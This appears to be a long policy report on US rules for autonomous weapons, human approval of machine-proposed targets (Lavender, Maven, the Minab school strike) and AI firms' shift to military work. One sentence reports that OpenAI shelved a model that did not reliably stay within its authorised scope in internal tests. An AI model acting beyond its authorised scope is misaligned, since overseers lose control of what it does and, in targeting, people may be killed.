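Suppose that the US Army wants the invented radar-hunting munition, which searches 300 square kilometres containing six non-targets and wrongly attacks 2% of those it meets. The Army can build and fly prototypes without senior approval, because the directive does not regulate research and experiments. It cannot use a prototype in war without that approval, because the directive defines "fielding" as putting a weapon into operational use and expressly includes prototypes.

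Before formal development, the Army's staff would work through the directive's flow chart to see whether the munition is exempt. The munition counts as autonomous, not semi-autonomous, even though an operator chooses the kind of radar it attacks, because under the 2023 text a type of target is not a "specific target group". No exemption applies, since the munition attacks rather than defends and destroys what it hits. The Army would therefore send its request to the under secretary for policy.

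The officials at this stage are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment when they plan and use the weapon
- the munition is designed to keep to its limits of time and area
- the design and the planned way of using it account for risks to non-targets, such as the weather station and the harbour radar
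- the design addresses safety, tampering and cybersecurity
- the Army has plans for realistic tests and for following the Pentagon's AI principles
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

The Army then develops and tests the munition. Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 5% when testers use decoys. With six non-targets in the search area, the expected number of wrongful attacks becomes 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 per sortie. The Army could improve the recognition software, or it could limit the search by rule to 100 square kilometres, which would leave two non-targets and reduce the figure to 0.10. Either change could satisfy the directive. The officials would have to decide whether 0.10 was acceptable.

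Before fielding the munition, the Army must show the officials that trained operators can understand the controls, that the training and tactics are ready, and that it can reprogram the munition fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also needs a way to monitor changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings, and lawyers must have completed their full review. If the officials refuse approval, the Army may not field the munition.

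Approval covers the munition only as the officials reviewed it. If the Army later wanted it to attack missile launchers as well as radars, or to search cities instead of desert, that would probably be a substantial change requiring both approvals again. The Army could avoid senior review by removing the autonomous mode, so that an operator chose each radar to attack. If a war started before the second approval, the Army's remaining option would be a waiver.

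### Changes from the 2012 text

The main differences, most of which Scharre identifies, are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| What tests must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it works |
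| Defence of bases | Exempt if the weapon is with the people it defends | Exempt even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if operator-supervised and aimed at equipment |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group, not a type of target |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No list of changes that require a new review | New review if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
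| AI principles | None | Five, adopted by the Pentagon in 2020 |
| Requests for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

The switch from "human operator" to "operator" changes nothing, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The new rule on networked defence matters more. Under the old text, people near the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned, but now the supervisor can be somewhere else. Breaking Defense interprets the rule as allowing the weapon to keep firing if the network fails and nobody is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

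The U.S. Department of Defense also dropped a sentence requiring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost communications. The practical difference may be small, because a drone intended to choose its own targets in that situation has an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review.

Under the five AI principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how the technology works and can audit it. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. It's unclear how this applies to a missile that nobody can recall after launch. Perhaps it is enough that the armed forces could withdraw the remaining missiles from service.

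Supporters and critics mostly agreed that the revision made approval easier to seek. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining whom to ask or how to start one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new procedure gave commanders and project managers "a green light", because they now knew which criteria to meet.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

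The confusion continued after the revision. In May 2025, after leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials were still citing a requirement that did not exist. The directive still bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not mention a "human in the loop", an omission he said was intentional. US policy does use the phrase for nuclear weapons, as the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions about using them.

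For other weapons, Horowitz wants a human to make an informed decision before the use of force. In one of his examples, a commander authorises an attack in an area where communications don't work, and an operator launches an air-to-air missile that finds a target with computer vision and destroys it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch. Horowitz thinks this involves human judgment in the same way as firing today's radar-guided missiles, and that the only difference is a smarter seeker.

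That understates the change, because Horowitz's missile selects the target itself, unlike an ordinary homing missile, and so would need senior review. His argument is stronger as an account of who is responsible, since identifiable people authorised the attack and launched the missile.

He finds other cases harder. An uncrewed aircraft might one day have orders to shoot down enemy bombers on a mission a commander had approved. An autonomous tank would be harder to build and test because it could meet so many kinds of targets and situations, and he expects it would need much more human oversight. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

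Horowitz recommended that officials stop talking about loops and refer instead to "human responsibility for the use of force", the phrase OpenAI used in 2026. This phrase describes the policy more accurately than "human in the loop". It is also a weaker commitment, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target.

### Software that the directive leaves out

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers manually. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the Pentagon saw no need to add them to the directive.

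The directive's rules for decision-support software seem to depend on where the software runs. If software in a missile launcher points out targets to an operator, the armed forces must test it against an adaptive enemy and certify that the operators have been trained. The screen must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. If the same software runs at a headquarters and sends coordinates to a separate launcher, the directive arguably requires none of this for the software. This depends on what counts as part of a "weapon system", and the directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for that term.

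If software passed the targets it chose straight to a launcher that fired on them, the combined system would select and engage targets without an operator, and would almost certainly count as an autonomous weapon. If a person approves each target, the classification changes, even if the approval takes two seconds, because the directive's definition sets no minimum for how long operators take or how much evidence they see.

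The Pentagon's AI principles still apply to software outside the directive. They require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for AI but, like the directive, they don't define "appropriate". This gap mattered more by 2026, when contracts for AI models on classified networks cited the directive.

### The objections of Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic

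Soon after the directive came out, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. They welcomed its new geographic limits but objected that it still did not explain what an "appropriate" level of judgment was or who would decide.

The United States replies to the first point that the vagueness is deliberate. Its working paper of August 2018 calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The directive partly answers the second point. The senior officials decide for the weapons they review, and the ordinary approval process covers exempt weapons, so every decision stays inside the Pentagon.

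The two groups also noticed that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control". The 2012 text, for example, included the phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners on 30 January 2023 that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to remove it. The groups want the word because it covers the physical act as well as the mental one. Deleting that phrase about unauthorized parties changed little in practice, since the new text still requires protection against interference by them, but it brought the directive into line with the American position in the CCW, where US delegates had repeatedly objected to "control".

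Another complaint, about the definition of an "unintended engagement", is weaker. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the Pentagon would now ignore accidental damage to civilian infrastructure. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new definition also ends by including "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", a phrase Human Rights Watch does not quote, so accidental damage still counts if it is serious enough.

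The objection about scope is correct, because the directive binds only the Pentagon. It does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies. The Pentagon could not fix this by redrafting its own directive, so the two groups asked for a national law or policy covering the whole government.

They also wanted the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and be open about its reviews. In a later defence of the directive, Horowitz argued that senior review adds no undue burden because its checklist restates requirements that every weapon already has to meet. On that view a waiver removes little, since the weapon must still be lawful and tested. But with a waiver, officials outside the armed service that wants the weapon no longer have to agree to it.

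The directive allows foreign sales and transfers of autonomous weapons under existing procedures. Human Rights Watch objected that this does nothing to stop the weapons from spreading, and that the United States loses exclusive control over a weapon once it leaves the country. Exports also pose a problem that Human Rights Watch did not raise, because senior review relies partly on American training, tactics and rules of engagement, and a foreign buyer may not have equivalents.

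Better drafting would not settle the disagreement behind these objections. Human Rights Watch and the clinic want to prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive would allow either kind if senior officials approved it. Horowitz thinks approval is easier to imagine for weapons that attack ships or aircraft than for weapons that attack individuals, but this is a prediction about what officials would accept, and they could change their minds.

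### Replicator and the missing record of approvals

On 28 August 2023, seven months after the revision, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a programme that seemed likely to test the revised directive. It was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, the systems included uncrewed ships, aircraft and ground vehicles, and Hicks presented them as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the programme's funding was uncertain and its details vague.

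The "autonomous" drones in this announcement might still leave the choice of targets to an operator. A drone that flies itself to an area but attacks only what an operator has selected is semi-autonomous under the directive and needs no senior review, and an unarmed drone is outside the directive. The Pentagon could therefore in principle have fielded thousands of Replicator drones without submitting any of them for review.

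Hicks's public assurances left unclear which kind of drone she meant. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," she said, as quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense* (2023). On Horowitz's account of responsibility, this would also be true of an autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that an official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, said in February 2024 that her team was consulting policy staff about how the directive applied to Replicator's weapons. The following month, the *ADA2 Killer Robots Letter* (2024), published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, asked Hicks and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to make clear that the programme would not involve autonomous weapons.

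Officials have disclosed just as little about approvals. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. After the revision, officials stopped saying whether any had. At the January 2023 briefing, the unnamed official said the department was always discussing which systems might need review, but he could not comment on individual weapons. In November 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Officials were still "tight-lipped" in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them.

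The change from a denial to a refusal to comment may mean that reviews had begun, or it may just reflect a stricter policy on what officials disclose.

### What Congress asked to know

Congress responded by asking for information, without limiting the weapons. Section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2024, the annual defence law, requires the Secretary of Defense to brief the defence committees within 30 days after any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons for it. The text, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, as *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), does not give Congress a vote on the change or advance notice of it.

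The act for 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, went further. Its section 1066 requires the Secretary to send the committees a report by 31 December 2025 and then every year until the end of 2029. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, those that have received a waiver, those still under review and those that failed to win approval, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The first report must also cover all earlier periods the Secretary considers relevant, so it should show whether any weapon had ever been through senior review.

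In December 2025 the act for 2026 required the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. Under section 1061 (text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*), the notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. The section also requires the yearly reports to cover waivers of "any legal review". Congress evidently thought such waivers were possible, even though a separate paragraph of the directive requires legal reviews. Both reporting duties extend to any successor to the directive, and Just Security noted in 2026 that an update was pending.

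The yearly reports must be unclassified, but they can have a classified annex, and the law does not require the Pentagon to publish them. Although their title refers to "approval and deployment", none of the four lists has to include where the armed forces have sent a weapon or what it has attacked. Weapons that are exempt from senior review need not appear, so Kallenborn's robot dog, or software that recommends targets to a person, could be in service without being on any of the lists.

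## Human approval of targets proposed by machines: evidence from wars and experiments

Under the Pentagon's definitions, a person who approves a target proposed by software has selected it, however little thought they gave it. Evidence from Gaza, from the 2026 war in Iran and from two experiments on recognising aircraft suggests that an approval is worth little unless the approver has information the software doesn't have. Someone who sees only the software's output has little reason to reject it.

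### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli army used to identify people in Gaza as bombing targets. The investigation drew on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research group at Utrecht University.

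According to Fortune (2024), Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants.

Early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt these lists. It did not require them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male.

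If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved every name in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. Checking that each target was a man would have caught few of the mistakes, because it catches only the women Lavender listed and can't distinguish a militant from a male civilian. Even ten minutes per name would achieve little unless the officer had independent evidence about the target, which might make 20 seconds enough.

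According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, adds that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. The military's reply is technically compatible with the officers' account, since an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has still made the decision. But the officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said.

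Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) doubt the 20-second figure. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, they call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", citing later press reporting. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under the rules of engagement.

On that reading, the important human judgment came earlier, when commanders set the system's confidence threshold. A lower threshold lengthens the list by adding people identified with less certainty. Commanders make this choice once, for thousands of people. The American standard allows such a judgment about acceptable error, but Article 36's standard does not, because nobody has examined the individual target.

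### Maven in exercises and in the Iran war

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It covers most of the steps between finding a target and striking it, which is more than Lavender reportedly did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the sequence. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite images or drone video and put a yellow box around them. The user selects one, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. A Pentagon official said this work used to take eight or nine systems.

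*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides the best-known measure of Maven's effect. In a series of exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000 staff.

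This comparison shows that Maven can save a great deal of labour, but not that 20 people would make as few mistakes in a real war, because the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets and not in a town full of civilians. Probasco also reports that army leaders hoped firing units would use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

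The United States used Maven on a large scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average is not the time spent on each target, because planners had prepared target lists before the war.

Accounts of what AI contributed that day are less consistent. Maven includes Claude, a large language model from the US company Anthropic. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and that the software generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets, but that figure may actually be the number of targets US forces struck. Official information is so scarce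 that a US senator could say there was "no reason to believe" AI had played any part in targeting, and ask for confirmation. Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, quoted her in *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". A reasonable argument for this is that software that collects data could leave analysts far more time to think about each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it.

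Whether it does so depends on how commanders use the time they save. Suppose preparing a target takes 100 minutes, including three for analysis, and software cuts the other 97 minutes to seven. A commander could prepare the same number of targets with 93 minutes of analysis for each, or keep the analysis at three minutes and prepare ten times as many targets. The tenfold increase in Iran suggests that commanders used much of the time saved to strike more targets.

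### The school in Minab

On the same day, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

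The fullest account so far is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Evidence that the site had changed was easy to find. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch, painted walls and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff used. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force.

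Staff entered the site into Maven with this old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare such lists and check that each target served the operation's aims. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why they expected this.

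Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. Two people who knew its contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often develop their own understanding of what such tools do.

The evidence therefore ties Maven to the strike, but it does not show that AI mistook a school for a base. People had classified the site years earlier, and no one corrected the entry. Maven processed that entry, and some of its users assumed that the software had checked it. Maven's involvement does not establish that Claude played a part, because a target can pass through Maven without a language model analysing it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, cites New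 York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. According to Futurism, officials told the newspaper that "human error" was ultimately to blame, whatever the inquiry found about AI.

"Human error" is a fair description, but it leaves out how the software affected what people did. Someone who expects an automatic warning about old data is less likely to check for it, and will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data is current. The same person might not have made the mistake with a paper file marked "last checked in 2015".

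The number of people involved gave less protection than one might expect. According to the Los Angeles Times, the targeting process has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Ekelhof relied on such a process when she argued that control belongs to the organisation as a whole, and the crew that fired the Tomahawks could hardly have discovered the school by themselves. But reviewers add protection only if they look at different evidence. If six reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing an error and check independently, there is a 1.6% chance that all six miss it. That chance can be as high as 50% if they all rely on the same database entry.

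The military's civilian-harm specialists, who might have looked at different evidence, did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Their work included mapping where civilians were and proposing less risky ways to strike. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory. The officials blamed its absence on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

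In July 2026 CNN reported that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike. CNN cited three sources, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, better software might have made little difference, because people had already warned their superiors, who went ahead anyway.

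Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded in a non-binding report that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported.

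The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike. Officials said the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate had each drafted provisions to force its release to Congress. Until the report is released, the claim that staff relied too heavily on AI rests on the accounts of anonymous officials, and outsiders can't check how much that reliance mattered compared with the bad data, the rush and the staff cuts.

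### Experiments with aircraft and advisers

Experiments can show what an officer would have decided without the machine, which wars rarely do. They usually test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and for the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a set of identifying features to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or completely hidden.

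After each answer, an adviser usually made a recommendation, and participants could keep their answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as an AI algorithm or as a human analyst, and either as extensively tested or as still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was right. Participants in a control condition received no advice.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on the AI varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured through knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that they come to see its limits as they learn more. Participants who got every practice round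 wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

Switching is a poor measure of bias, however, because people also switch when good advice corrects a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin. Following an adviser may be sensible for someone that uncertain. The participants were also members of the public, who don't approve targets.

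Kahn and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could see from the picture whether the AI was right.

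| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all the rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They were also better at recognising aircraft, but the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' behaviour, but say they cannot prove it.

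Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The number of rounds casts doubt on this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and they count 516. That total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, cadets who kept a correct answer may have been counted as rejecting correct advice, and the 44% is much too high as a measure of aversion. This would not explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often.

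The result is encouraging for the American position, which Horowitz, who co-wrote both studies, helped shape at the Pentagon. But it covers a narrow situation. The cadets took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, for a small course bonus, and no commander was waiting for a list of targets. They could also check the advice against a picture, whereas an officer looking at a Lavender score would have had nothing comparable unless somebody fetched the raw intelligence.

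The experiment also did not test the kind of mistake that officials describe in Minab. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. They could test only the first kind, because participants could revise an answer only when advice appeared. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong advice might still take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

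Better individual judgment would not help if the organisation's rules discouraged people from using it. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The resulting errors would come from senior officers' decisions, not from automation bias. The +972 account of Lavender fits this description, because the army reportedly told officers they did not need to examine the evidence.

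### How reliable machines weaken the check

Improving the software does not necessarily improve the judgement of the person using it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong in half the conditions that included it. A real system that was wrong so often would soon be withdrawn, so the experiments may understate how much people come to trust a machine that is usually right.

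The invented radar-hunting munition shows why this matters for planning. Better recognition reduced its expected wrongful attacks from 0.12 to 0.04 per sortie. A planner who added an operator to stop two in three of the remaining wrongful attacks might expect 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 0.013 per sortie. But if the operator sees so few mistakes that they stop paying attention and catch only one in ten, the figure is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, almost three times what the planner expected.

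The munition with the inattentive operator is still much safer than the original one, but the operator no longer makes a real decision about each attack. A planner could guard against this by occasionally giving the operator test cases with known errors and measuring how many the operator catches.

### When the machine could correct the person

People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the Vincennes, who rejected their computer's correct information about the Iranian airliner. A rule that gave the crew more control would not have saved the passengers. By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn blame the Patriot accidents of 2003 on an error in the automated system combined with an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. The two cases don't support a general rule about whether to trust the machine or the person.

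The aircraft experiment offers some evidence that people can use a machine's advice well. Among participants who doubted their own ability, those with more background in AI made better use of the advice, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70% as that background increased.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, uses his own mistake to argue for machine assistance. During a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they attacked the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that combined sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, however, where a child crouching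 by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

Palantir has since added something similar to Maven. According to a person familiar with the work, the new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The source told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Neither account includes the number of bad targets the checks miss, which is needed to judge them.

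Still, this is probably a safer use of AI than proposing targets, because staff lose time if a checking tool wrongly flags a real military base, but people may die if a tool that proposes targets wrongly lists a school. The checking tool becomes dangerous when staff treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid. Some Central Command personnel had already made roughly that assumption about Maven.

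Language models make the reviewer's job harder in another way. The adviser in the aircraft experiments gave one of two answers, which participants could compare with a picture. A model that ranks targets and drafts the legal justification gives the reviewer a complete argument for striking, and the reviewer has to notice what is missing from it. Anthropic raised the reliability of such models as an issue in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Such confidence would not have protected the school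 in Minab, where the missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen.

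## How general-purpose AI models reached classified networks, 2024 to January 2026

At the beginning of 2024, OpenAI's published rules still banned military use, and Google had promised not to work on weapons. In early March 2026, Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which is one side's account in a lawsuit. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's national security uses.

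### Suppliers relax their rules

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses, as The Intercept first reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new policy still barred customers from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. According to Verdict, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work.

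Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, called the remaining language in OpenAI's policy vague and questioned how the company would enforce it (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare*). For example, software that only ranks targets is not a weapon under the Pentagon's definitions, but a customer could reasonably wonder whether it counts as "using weapons" under OpenAI's policy.

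Anthropic kept its general rules but wrote exceptions for governments. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use the company may allow, and says that the bans on domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons remain. The Pentagon's terms were looser than this page suggests and by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), though they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

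In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. According to the announcement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), Claude would help officials in time-sensitive situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* reported that Meta had also recently opened its Llama models to defence partners.

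Google made its pledge in 2018, when protests over its work on Project Maven led it to let that contract lapse, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It ruled out AI for weapons and for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. Google dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025, citing the national security of democracies. Its new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Even the old pledge might not have stopped the Pentagon from using a general-purpose model to rank targets, since injuring people is not such a model's principal purpose.

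### The government's own list of prohibited uses

The Biden administration meanwhile wrote limits of its own. On 24 October 2024 Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, directed national security agencies to manage the risks of the AI they used. The details are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited nine kinds of use. Most concerned civil rights, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. Two concerned the use of force directly:

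- Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff responsible for those estimates.
- They had to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, as the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised.

The rule on casualty estimates is really a permission with conditions, and one condition is that staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

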